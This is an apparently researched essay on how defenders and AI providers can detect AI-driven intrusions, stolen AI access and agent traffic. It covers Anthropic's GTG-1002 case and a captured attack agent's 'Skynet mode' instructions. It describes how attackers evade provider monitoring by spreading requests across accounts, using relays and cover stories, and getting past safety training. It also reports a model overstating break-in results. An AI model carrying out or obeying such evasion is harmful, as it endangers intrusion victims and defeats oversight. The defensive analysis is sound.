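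Patching gives only limited protection. *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), Positive Technologies' summary of findings by the security company Mandiant, gives an average "time-to-exploit" of minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically used a weakness before a patch or public disclosure. A later patch closes that route but doesn't remove an intruder who has already obtained working passwords.

An AI agent can also wait without using any inference, whereas a human team needs pay and may move to other work. The controlling program can save its notes and start the model again a month later. The same attacker can wait at many targets at once. Suppose each target has a 0.5% chance per day of discovering the intruder or happening to shut it out. Over the seven months needed for 1,000 well-hidden requests, the intruder would keep access to about 35% of targets. An attacker who needs one particular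 company would probably lose access to it, but one who began with 1,000 targets would still have about 350. The estimate assumes that targets discover the intruder independently, but one victim who recognised the attacker's tools could warn the others.

Human intruders already differ in how fast they act. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* reports that in 2025 criminal groups aimed for immediate impact, while sophisticated espionage groups and insiders aimed to stay as long as possible. The median time between an intrusion and its discovery, called dwell time, was 14 days overall. For espionage and for North Koreans working undercover as IT staff, it was 122 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the patient groups may stay hidden longer than the medians suggest.

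Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, shows how long a careful human intruder can stay inside a system. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and other partners, reports signs that the group kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations.

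The group relied on "living off the land", which means using the administrative tools already installed on a system instead of malware that a scanner might recognise. It logged in with valid accounts and studied how staff normally behaved. The agencies believe that in some cases it may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours so as not to trigger alerts. Once it had legitimate accounts, it did very little except explore the network and renew its access. At one victim, it probably copied the database of user accounts and passwords from three servers over four years.

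This approach suited Volt Typhoon's aims. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis, which requires a lasting foothold but little data. A group that wanted a company's whole archive or a quick ransom couldn't have been so quiet. Weak monitoring probably helped too. CISA notes that some victims were smaller organisations with limited security, and it urges operators to make sure logging is on. The group also deleted selected log entries, which the square-root law doesn't cover because it assumes that Willie keeps all his measurements.

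An AI agent could in principle show the same restraint, since using existing tools and working only during office hours take little computing. It is unclear whether current agents would do so reliably for years. AISI's simulated attacks offer little evidence about this because they carried no penalty for setting off alarms.

### How defenders can improve the odds

A defender can make a small signal easier to see by using a narrower baseline. Suppose the service with 10,000 requests an hour divides its traffic into 25 groups of 400, perhaps by customer or by server. Each group's hourly count has a standard deviation of 20, so an attacker who adds 100 requests an hour to one group stands out by 5 standard deviations in the first hour. Even if the group's normal rate is uncertain by 5%, the excess is about 3.5 standard deviations.

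Narrower baselines require more comparisons, which create more chances of a false alarm. Checking 25 groups every hour at a threshold of 3 standard deviations would produce about 0.8 false alarms a day, which one analyst could handle. The attacker can respond by adding 4 requests to every group instead of 100 to one, which would make the attack hard to detect again. But the attacker would need access to all 25 groups, and could make a mistake each time they take over another account or server.

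Combining weak signals helps when attacks are rare. Suppose a sign, such as a login from an unfamiliar network, appears in 90% of malicious sessions and 5% of harmless ones. Alone, it is nearly worthless because it flags 50,000 of every million harmless sessions. But it multiplies the odds of an attack by 18, and each further independent sign of the same strength does so again. If the odds start at about 1 to 100,000, four such signs in one session make an attack about as likely as not, and five make it about 95% likely.

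The signs are rarely independent. A developer who leaves coding agents running overnight on a rented server may connect from an unfamiliar network at unusual hours and issue rapid commands, all for one innocent reason. Multiplying the odds as though these signs were independent would make the developer look far more suspicious than the evidence justifies. Signals from different observers are probably more valuable, because a provider's record of what a model wrote and a target's record of a strange login are less likely to share an innocent cause. The two organisations have to share their records to combine these signals.

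Decoys, whether whole machines like the honeypots described earlier or single files and accounts, see almost no normal activity, so by the square-root formula an attacker can hide almost nothing there, however long they wait. Bash and colleagues note the same for radio, where Alice cannot hide at all if Willie's channel has no noise. Curious employees and automatic scanners still cause false alarms, but a defender can investigate a few of those a year. An agent that tries every machine and account it finds will probably touch a decoy eventually, but an intruder as selective as Volt Typhoon might use a handful of real accounts for years without touching one.

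## What the company serving the model can see

A model provider can usually read an attacker's requests as well as count them. If a hosted model attacked the online shop, the provider would receive the shop's web address, the result of every command, and perhaps some of the stolen customer records.

The provider also has the customer's email address and payment method, the internet addresses the customer connects from and the time of every request. Comparing these details across accounts can show that one group controls several of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers misuse of the company's Claude models, describes an account that someone used to draft a grant application for research on poxviruses. The account's owner had created it shortly beforehand with a randomly generated email address and connected through American servers that hid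 the user's location. Anthropic traced the logins to intermediary machines that a banned set of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller who was passing on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers, which the text of the application could not have revealed.

### From a flag to a ban

A provider has too many customers for staff to read everything they send, so it relies first on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "possible malware". A classifier can block a request before the model answers it, or flag it for someone to review. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models now automatically block clearly prohibited work, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic has a separate programme for verified security professionals, which handles riskier requests that could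 come from either an attacker or a defender.

Besides its classifiers, Anthropic gets leads from its enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public information, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Its inquiry into a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, for example, began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. Investigators review the activity, try to work out who is responsible and ban the accounts. They then use what they learned to improve the classifiers, and share some of it with governments and other companies.

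Banning the first account immediately would warn an attacker who may have others. When accounts appear to belong to a relay service, Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind them instead of banning them individually. This can remove more accounts at once, but the attacker can keep working during the investigation. When the evidence is weaker, Anthropic can ask a customer to prove their identity and ban anyone who fails.

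### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributes, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

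The operators chose the targets and built a framework that connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary open-source security testing tools. The framework split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and assigned them to separate copies of the model. The operators also claimed to work for a security firm running a defensive test.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the work. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. For instance, they decided when to move from exploring a network to breaking in, and which data to take. In one example from the full report, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

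Anthropic says little about how it noticed the attack. The full report attributes detection to "the sustained nature of the attack", without naming a classifier, a threshold or a request that revealed the group. The phrase suggests that weak evidence built up over time, but it leaves open whether Anthropic counted requests, compared accounts or recognised a pattern in what the group asked for.

Anthropic's announcement originally gave the request rate as "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. At three requests a second, if the model needs ten seconds to answer each one, about 30 copies must be working at once. No person could type that fast, so software must have been sending the requests. But many honest customers use software too, and it can send requests just as quickly. Help Net Security's *One runaway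 AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an article about a Mandiant report, describes a company's accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, which is over four a second.

Anthropic also points out that far more data went into the model than text came out, and takes this as confirmation that the model was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. Once investigators know about the theft, this imbalance helps establish how the group used the model. It would be a poor way to detect attacks by itself, because a coding agent that reads a large program and changes three lines produces the same imbalance.

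### How far the attackers had got

Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. At one technology company, the model searched databases, extracted data and identified proprietary information. There is also evidence that the group gave other teams lasting access after the first intrusions, and banning its Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks. Anthropic doesn't separate what the group achieved before detection from what it achieved during the ten-day investigation that followed. It says the false story about defensive testing kept the group unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign.

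The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that detection came within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. The figure appears in its account of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing where Logan Graham of Anthropic testified. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so any found on the last day of the investigation could have been in use for more than three weeks.

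Even with full transcripts, a provider can't treat the model's report of a successful break-in as proof that one happened. Claude often overstated its findings, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its claims, and an investigator reading the transcripts would have to do the same. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but doesn't explain how.

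### What critics said was missing

Outside researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders can look for in their own records. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* lists them first among the details that good incident reports tend to include but this one lacked. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, made the same complaint and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that the report did not indicate how Anthropic had attributed the attack. Other experts doubted that the operation was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over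 claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*.

Publishing indicators would have answered only some of this. Anthropic notified affected organisations privately, but without published indicators, a company it had missed could not search its own logs for the attackers' addresses. A list of addresses would not show who chose each command, though. An outsider would need to read the transcripts to check the 80–90% figure, and only Anthropic and the attackers have them. The estimate may well be right, but it comes from one company, which was describing misuse of its own product and had an interest in how people understood the case.

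Anthropic's September 2026 report partly answers the complaint by including indicators for several cases, such as internet addresses attackers used and domains they controlled.

### What later cases add

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100. It used 30 techniques, which was more than the median of 16 but fewer than several low-risk accounts used. GTG-1002 stood out because its framework linked the techniques into a nearly automatic attack. A provider that ranked accounts by volume or variety could therefore have ranked it below much less dangerous customers.

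The tasks that accounts used the model for were more informative. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network) scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, because Guru and colleagues included the model's contribution to the harm in the score. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it can't show how undetected accounts behaved.

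The September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and indicates that GTG-1002's approach has spread. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that all these attackers used less advanced ones.

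Another group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuild it until the products no longer did. This made the malware harder to detect at the target, but it also meant the provider received a long series of requests to alter malicious software. An attacker who uses a hosted model to hide from the target may therefore leave more evidence with the provider.

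That evidence is useful only if the provider reacts quickly. In one of these intrusions, a criminal group went from a stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes another attack in which a group of agents compromised thousands of credentials in less than six hours. A ten-day investigation is too slow to prevent such thefts, although it may protect the next victim. Automatic blocking can act in time, but it relies on much less evidence than an investigator would have.

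### Judging many requests together

An attacker can get past a check of single requests by splitting a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. The company can sometimes detect such a job by examining many requests together. In a fraud case from the September 2026 report, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps. Its instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. But across two weeks of traffic, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented people talking to at least 25,000 real ones.

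A monitor for intrusions could combine weak signs in the same way by keeping a running score for each account. If one account in 100,000 is running an attack, and a certain kind of request is twice as common in attacks as in ordinary work, 17 independent requests of that kind from one account make it slightly more likely than not that the account is running an attack. But if the attacker spreads those requests across 17 accounts, each account's score stays too low to raise suspicion unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong together.

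The monitor also has trouble distinguishing attackers from legitimate security testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. A real test and a real attack can involve nearly the same sequence of requests. Reading more of the sequence gives stronger evidence of a break-in, but doesn't show whether the system's owner agreed to it. GTG-1002's cover story exploited this ambiguity. Proof of the tester's identity and the owner's permission would resolve it better than a more sensitive classifier. Anthropic similarly found that a classifier can't reliably infer a user's intent in highly technical biology work that could serve good or bad ends, and concluded that providers also need information about the account and the institution behind it.

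Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing signals for multistep autonomous work, the model's decisions to change direction during an attack, and the use of connected tools. They give no detection or false-positive rates, so it is hard to tell whether these signals would have exposed GTG-1002 sooner. Using an agent is not enough to justify suspicion, because Claude Code, which about 80% of the banned accounts used, is also a standard tool for software developers.

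A monitor that looks back over weeks of activity needs stored requests, but some customers use services with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep the content after answering. Anthropic found that a platform for life-science researchers in countries Anthropic doesn't serve had used such a service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

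### Relays and mass-produced accounts

Attackers have also started to automate how they get accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two groups that it links to China. One tried to use a publicly available script that gets past the puzzles and text-message codes meant to stop automated sign-ups, registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The other used relay software to pool accounts from several providers. A relay sits between the user and the provider, so the provider sees the relay's internet address instead of the user's. Mandiant's report also mentions relays and automated registration, but it isn't independent confirmation because Mandiant belongs to Google and drew on Google Threat Intelligence Group's observations.

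A relay can hide an attacker by mixing the attacker's requests with those of other customers in one account, or by spreading them over so many accounts that none looks busy. Figures from Anthropic's September 2026 report suggest how thinly requests can be spread. They describe Chinese AI companies that, according to Anthropic, secretly collected Claude's answers to train their own models. These companies were not breaking into networks, but an intruder could use the same kind of account pool. The last column gives the average number of exchanges per account, though real relays may not divide them evenly.

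| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 day | 860 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |

Six exchanges a day is fewer than many people have with a chatbot. An agent that needed 1,000 requests for an intrusion could send each one from a different account in a pool as large as Moonshot's.

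Spreading the work this way leaves other traces. When an agent switches accounts mid-job, the new account has to resend the earlier turns or a summary of them. A provider that compares text across accounts could notice long identical passages. Providers also generally keep each customer's cached results separate, so the model has to process the repeated text again, which takes more computing. An attacker can avoid much of this by giving each account its own small job, as GTG-1002's framework did for its copies of the model. The framework then has to keep track of the whole attack and pass on anything one copy discovers that another needs.

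The relay can also link the accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests providers look for the network infrastructure that relay services use. Identifying a relay can expose thousands of accounts at once, though it doesn't show which of the relay's customers sent a particular request. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

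### Models that no provider watches

None of these methods works against an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately, because no company has an account to ban or transcripts to read. If the attacker instead pays a company to run the model, that company can choose to monitor the requests much as Anthropic does.

How well provider monitoring protects against attacks therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, so the two open-weight models it compared were about level with closed models from around the start of 2026. Those closed models are probably newer than any GTG-1002 could have used in September 2025. If performance on the institute's tasks carries over to real networks, a group with enough hardware could now repeat that campaign without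 any provider seeing it.

The most capable closed models still have an advantage, but it may not last long. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's April 2026 result on the institute's simulated network between about August and November 2026. This projection is rough because the lag is based on only two models and could grow or shrink.

The September 2026 report shows that some attackers still prefer hosted models, even though they have to steal credentials or keep replacing banned accounts to use them. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Hosted models may perform better or be less trouble to run. But Anthropic sees only the attackers who use its models, so its cases can't show how many others have moved to models they run themselves.

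## Attacks run on stolen AI access and hijacked machines

An attacker who uses someone else's model doesn't need to open an account or buy hardware. In LLMjacking, the attacker uses a stolen login, so the victim pays and the provider's records show the victim's name. If the provider bans the account, the attacker loses only the login. An established account may also attract less suspicion than a new one because it has a payment history and months of ordinary requests.

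The stolen name can also mislead the target. In September 2026, Google reported the theft of thousands of credentials by an attacker who first broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up the agents from there. According to SiliconANGLE, the traffic apparently came from that organisation's addresses, so anyone who looked up the source would have found a real business.

Many attackers start by stealing an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the account to charge. Others look for models that people have left open to the internet on their own machines. Sysdig (2026), a cloud security company, cites a count of about 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. An intruder in a company's cloud account can also start new machines there and run a model on them.

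Some attackers buy AI access that others have stolen. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), which covers a report by Google and Mandiant, describes a service called Jet Night that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month. Google believes the service can make a profit only by using stolen keys. Similar services charge $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). At those prices, the 100 million tokens budgeted for AISI's simulated network attack would cost $10 to $2,500.

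### What the victim can see

Attackers can run up very large bills with stolen AI access. In some of the cases Mandiant handled in 2026, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and the worst reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. One thief who supplied keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million, or about $2 a call.

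Reselling access to many customers produces bills of that size, but a single intrusion would cost far less. One full attempt at the simulated attack costs roughly $425 with Mythos Preview, by the earlier estimate. If a company normally spends $10,000 a day on AI, its bill for that day would rise by about 4%, which it could easily attribute to a busy day.

Billing data is also slow to reveal a theft. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud activity log shows a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. The victim of an eight-hour theft would therefore see the charges only after it had ended. InfoQ adds that an alarm on AI spending alone reacts sooner than one on the whole cloud bill, because a small increase is easier to see against a narrower baseline.

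Account owners can see request counts sooner than costs, but the counts can miss the start of a theft. One group collected keys from public code repositories and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. Owners may also have no record of what the requests contained unless they chose to keep the text.

Processor load reveals a theft only if the attacker uses the victim's own machines, since using a stolen API key puts no load on them. In one case that Mandiant investigated, the intruder used both paid models and rented hardware. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026) reports that the intruder asked the cloud company to raise the victim's limit on AI chips, then started several large machines. The intruder also created a new account with editing rights and changed the firewall so outsiders could reach the new system.

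Each of those changes left an entry in the victim's records. Most companies make such changes far less often than they call a model, so an intruder has little ordinary activity to hide among. Avoiding limits on the request rate can leave more entries. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a thief who did this by repeatedly creating and deleting short-lived accounts. That would keep the number of requests from each account low, but a company that normally creates a few accounts a month should notice dozens in a day.

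New network destinations can also help reveal an attack, since a resale service has to connect the victim's account to people the company has never dealt with. Attackers try to make these traces look familiar. One registered a web address resembling the name of a machine inside the victim's network and used it to pass the stolen access to a resale service. Another disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for reducing bills. Someone skimming the logs might miss both, but comparing the logs with the company's list of its own machines and accounts would expose them.

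### A flood of requests, and a harmless one

The security company CrowdStrike described an intrusion in May 2026 that left these traces. According to Business Standard (2026), a financially motivated attacker obtained a long-term key to a company's cloud account, checked the account's identity and permissions, tried to use the AI models, and was blocked. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and completed the cloud company's requirements for using the models. SiliconANGLE reports that these requirements included a form describing the intended use.

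The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling, an automatic limit on the rate of requests, held back the rest. CrowdStrike said many of the requests appeared to come from customers whose traffic the attacker was routing through the account. The questions and answers varied in length, which fits many people with different purposes better than one company's application.

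An alarm on request volume would have gone off during those two minutes, but one on the refused attempts or the change in permissions could have gone off before the first successful call.

A company can generate a flood of AI requests without an intruder. According to Help Net Security, the accounting agent in Mandiant's report got stuck in a loop, ran up about $50,000 in charges in under an hour and disrupted live business transactions. Each call cost about $3, slightly more than the Jet Night thief's calls. The table compares the agent's request rate with those of three thefts, including one in which a botnet used leaked credentials.

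| Case | Calls | Period | Calls per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's intruder, first burst | nearly 200,000 | 2 minutes | about 1,700 |
| Botnet with leaked credentials | millions | about 24 hours | more than 20 |
| Thief supplying Jet Night | over 500,000 | under 8 hours | more than 17 |
| Accounting agent, no intruder | over 15,000 | under an hour | more than 4 |

The accounting agent is the slowest of the four, but its speed can't be used to set a threshold for detecting attacks. A popular customer-service program might make hundreds of calls a second every day, while a careful thief might make four an hour. The owner can tell from the volume that something has changed, but needs other evidence to find out what.

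That evidence could include where the requests came from, which account sent them, and what the account did beforehand. A company's own agent normally runs from a known machine with permissions it has had for some time. A program in a loop also tends to repeat nearly the same request, unlike the varied requests in CrowdStrike's case. Mandiant's March 2026 report, *AI risk and resilience*, recommends watching the order in which an agent uses its tools. For example, it is suspicious if an agent reads a database and immediately calls an outside service.

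Suppose a large company has ten runaway programs for every stolen key. When requests spike, the odds that someone has stolen a key are then 1 to 10. If an unfamiliar network appears in 80% of thefts and 5% of runaways, its presence multiplies those odds by 16 and raises the probability of theft to about 62%. If a recent change in permissions appears in 60% of thefts and 3% of runaways, it multiplies the odds by another 20, and the probability reaches about 97%. These figures are invented, and a team that has just launched a new agent on a new server would show both signs.

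Such signs can expose a thief who has made almost no requests. In June 2026, without a spike in volume to go on, the security company Darktrace flagged an account that tried a command it had not used for at least three months, from an address in Vietnam. Most of the account's earlier activity had come from Amazon's own addresses. The account then tried and failed to list and call AI models, and attempted to create a new user, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

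Limits on requests and spending are useful even when nobody knows the cause of a flood of requests. A cap of ten requests a second would have cut the first burst in CrowdStrike's case to 1,200 requests. It would not have slowed the accounting agent, for which a spending limit was needed, and it would not have hindered an intrusion that needs only 1,000 requests in total.

### Spreading the theft

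Resellers of stolen AI access already spread usage across dozens or even hundreds of stolen credentials so that no single victim's usage stands out, according to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*. One service had 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone. If the Jet Night thief had spread the same calls over 55 keys and 30 days, each victim would have seen about 300 extra calls and $600 in charges a day. A large business might not notice that, though a small one probably would.

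Resellers also have a reason to hurry, because the victim can cancel a key at any time. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably after victims cancelled keys. An attacker who wants the model for a single intrusion has less reason to hurry and may prefer a key that keeps working. According to GajShield, a security vendor, thieves took a key from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, and the key reportedly worked for about three weeks. GajShield puts the stolen credits at about $600,000, an average of nearly $29,000 a day. An organisation that runs models constantly may find even that much extra use hard to detect.

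### An attack agent sent to a decoy

The resale cases show people stealing AI access, but seldom what the buyers do with it. Symantec, another security company, got a closer look in the summer of 2026 with a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service. An attack tool found the decoy and sent it a complete set of working instructions, apparently meant for a real model to carry out.

The instructions included about 74 tool definitions, which specify the commands a model can use and how to use them. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the tools covered scanning the internet for targets, breaking into common web software, copying databases and controlling a botnet. In a passage they called "Skynet" mode, the operators told the model to act without asking permission, for up to 100,000 steps. In other passages, they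 tried to get round the model's safety training by presenting password theft as ordinary software development.

Running this agent on a hijacked model would leave a distinctive trace for the model's owner to find. The program that controls an agent commonly sends the tool definitions with every request. At 200 tokens each, 74 definitions would add almost 15,000 tokens of nearly identical text to every step. An owner who kept the requests could easily search for that text. If each step took ten seconds, the full 100,000 steps would keep the model working for more than 11 days.

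The cost to the owner could still be small. A graphics card drawing 300 watts for those 11 days would use about 83 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly $12 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner would get no bill for tokens from a provider, and someone who leaves a model open to the internet may not be monitoring its load either.

The decoy recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to find models, use stolen keys or locate exposed configuration files, so the total is a poor measure of how widely the "Skynet" agent had spread. The people involved are also hard to count because addresses change. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode'* reports that the agent stole credentials and installed software, but notes that Symantec's report does not include the number of attackers or victims.

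A decoy could not have established those results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that it did not run the attacker's tools, so the agent never reached a victim through it. The captured text is good evidence of what the operators wanted, but it does not show whether a real model would have obeyed, how many of the 100,000 steps it would have taken, or how often it would have broken in.

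Other companies have seen similar attempts. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an attacker who used exposed AI infrastructure to direct Strix, an autonomous security-testing agent, at a live French shopping site. Strix's instructions called for more than 2,000 steps without stopping for permission. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to plan the work of an automated hacking tool. These cases suggest that Symantec's find was not isolated, but they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

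### The older case of illicit mining

Defenders had experience with stolen computing long before LLMjacking. For years, criminals have put cryptocurrency miners on other people's machines, a practice known as cryptojacking. A miner repeats a calculation to find a result that earns a reward. Its expected income is proportional to the amount of calculation it does, so the criminal wants the machine busy day and night.

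That makes mining relatively easy to detect by processor load. If a web server normally uses 20% of its processor and suddenly uses 95% at three in the morning, its owner has good reason to investigate. A criminal can limit the miner to a tenth of the processor, but then earns only a tenth as much. An attacker who wants the online shop's customer records loses much less by going slowly, because the records are worth about the same whether the model takes an hour or a day to find them.

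The normal load on AI hardware is also different. Accelerators are expensive and their owners try to keep them busy, so high usage may reflect only legitimate work. Cryptocurrency mining also leaves signs that an attacker's requests to a language model don't, such as a known mining program or regular messages to the service that coordinates the miners.

Miners have become harder to spot as well. Akamai, an internet services company, analysed a program used in attacks on its AI honeypot. The program could install a miner and give the attacker remote control. It posed as harmless system activity and communicated through a peer-to-peer network, in which infected machines pass messages among themselves, so defenders had no single command server to block. Symantec's decoy also received a mining script, a day after the attack agent's instructions and from a different address. The script seems to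 have been written for servers that handle video from security cameras, where few owners would check the processor load.

LLMjacking is currently often easier to notice than cryptojacking because resellers use stolen keys so quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google contrasting the "gradual resource consumption" of cryptojacking with LLMjacking charges that jump within hours. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking in future because it is so profitable. Resale causes the sudden charges, so watching for them offers little protection against an intruder who needs the model for one job.

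### What a cloud company can learn

Before a cloud company rents customers powerful hardware or gives them access to a model, it might ask for proof of identity, a working payment method and a description of the planned use. These checks make it harder for a criminal to open an account under a false name, but they do much less to stop a thief who takes over an account that has already passed them.

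In CrowdStrike's case, the attacker filled in the form as an administrator of a real company, so any check of the company's identity would have succeeded. A better check would be to contact someone at the company by a route the intruder doesn't control, such as a phone number registered years earlier. The request for more AI chips in Mandiant's case was another good opportunity for such a check. The delay would annoy some honest customers, but most don't make such requests every week.

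A cloud company can also compare activity across its customers, which no single victim can do. It might see one outside address using keys from 55 unrelated businesses, which would be very hard to explain innocently. Thieves can reduce the risk of being caught this way by rotating addresses.

The owner of the hardware can measure how busy the chips are and how much data moves between machines without reading any of the data. Training a large model tends to keep many chips working in step, with heavy traffic between them, while answering requests produces a more irregular load. A cloud company might therefore notice when a customer who has run only a website for three years starts training a model. Sysdig describes an intrusion of roughly this kind, in which the attacker moved through 19 identities in a company's Amazon account, used its paid AI models and started machines with graphics chips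 for training.

But patterns of load, like token counts, cannot distinguish an attack from software development. To tell them apart, the cloud company would have to read the requests or the contents of the machine's memory, and many customers would object. Hospitals, law firms and research laboratories rent machines on the understanding that the company will not look inside. Some customers also use hardware that encrypts memory so that the company cannot read it.

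This objection is stronger if few servers are running attacks. Suppose one in 10,000 rented AI servers is running an attack, and a test of load patterns wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If staff read the data on every flagged server, they would search about 100 innocent customers for each attacker they found. Load patterns can also be sensitive, because a competitor could use them to tell when a company starts training a new model.

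When someone has hijacked a customer's account, the conflict is much smaller. The cloud company can warn the customer based on signs visible from outside, and the customer can read its own logs and decide whether the activity belongs there. A customer who rented the machines to carry out an attack would reply that nothing is wrong, so the cloud company would need other evidence, such as a complaint from the target, before it had good grounds to look inside.

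## What encrypted traffic reveals about an AI agent

A network operator has much the same problem as a cloud company that won't look inside its customers' machines. It can measure the encrypted traffic between an agent and its model but can't read it. Many intrusion detectors compare the content of traffic with patterns from known attacks, and Feng and Sakurai (2025), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, note that attackers can evade them by encrypting that content. The operator can still see metadata, including the size, timing and direction of packets. Researchers use this metadata to work out what produced the traffic, a technique called traffic fingerprinting.

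### Why encryption leaves a pattern

Encryption normally changes a message's length very little, because padding every message to the same length would waste capacity. An observer can still see each message's approximate length, its timing, and the address the network needs to deliver it.

Language models can leak more than most online services because they generate text one token at a time, and many providers send each piece as soon as it is ready. Packet sizes then follow word lengths. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, give the example of pieces 6, 6, 3 and 2 characters long, which fit the opening "Sure, there is a" if each piece includes its space. Earlier researchers used such sequences to reconstruct chatbots' replies. Major providers have since started putting several tokens in one packet and padding it, for instance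 to a multiple of 32 bytes, which largely defeats that attack.

This kind of padding doesn't hide the larger pattern of an agent's traffic. When the controlling program resends 100,000 tokens of earlier text, about 400 KB leaves the machine in one burst. A few seconds later a short command comes back, perhaps 200 bytes of text. The connection goes quiet while the program runs the command, and then another, slightly larger burst leaves. A person using a chatbot instead tends to send short questions, receive longer answers, and pause irregularly to read and type.

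The agent's tools also add patterns to the traffic. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the traffic from Claude Code working with a DeepSeek model. When the agent searched the web, most of the traffic still went to the model provider, because Claude Code passes searches to the provider. When the agent opened a specific page, the traffic included an address lookup followed by a download from that site. Zhang and colleagues saw similar differences in ChatGPT. For example, an image request produced some text, then a wait, then a large transfer.

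### From captured packets to a decision

Zhang and colleagues built a classifier called AgentPrint, which works in four steps:

1. The observer records the time, direction and size of every packet. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network could do this, and so could an internet provider.
2. AgentPrint divides the recording into 1,800 equal slices of time. In each slice it counts the packets and the bytes going each way, so every conversation becomes a table of 7,200 numbers, whatever its length.
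3. The researchers train a neural network on recordings of agents they ran themselves, for which they know the right answers.
4. Given a new recording, the network scores each agent it knows, and the observer picks the highest score.

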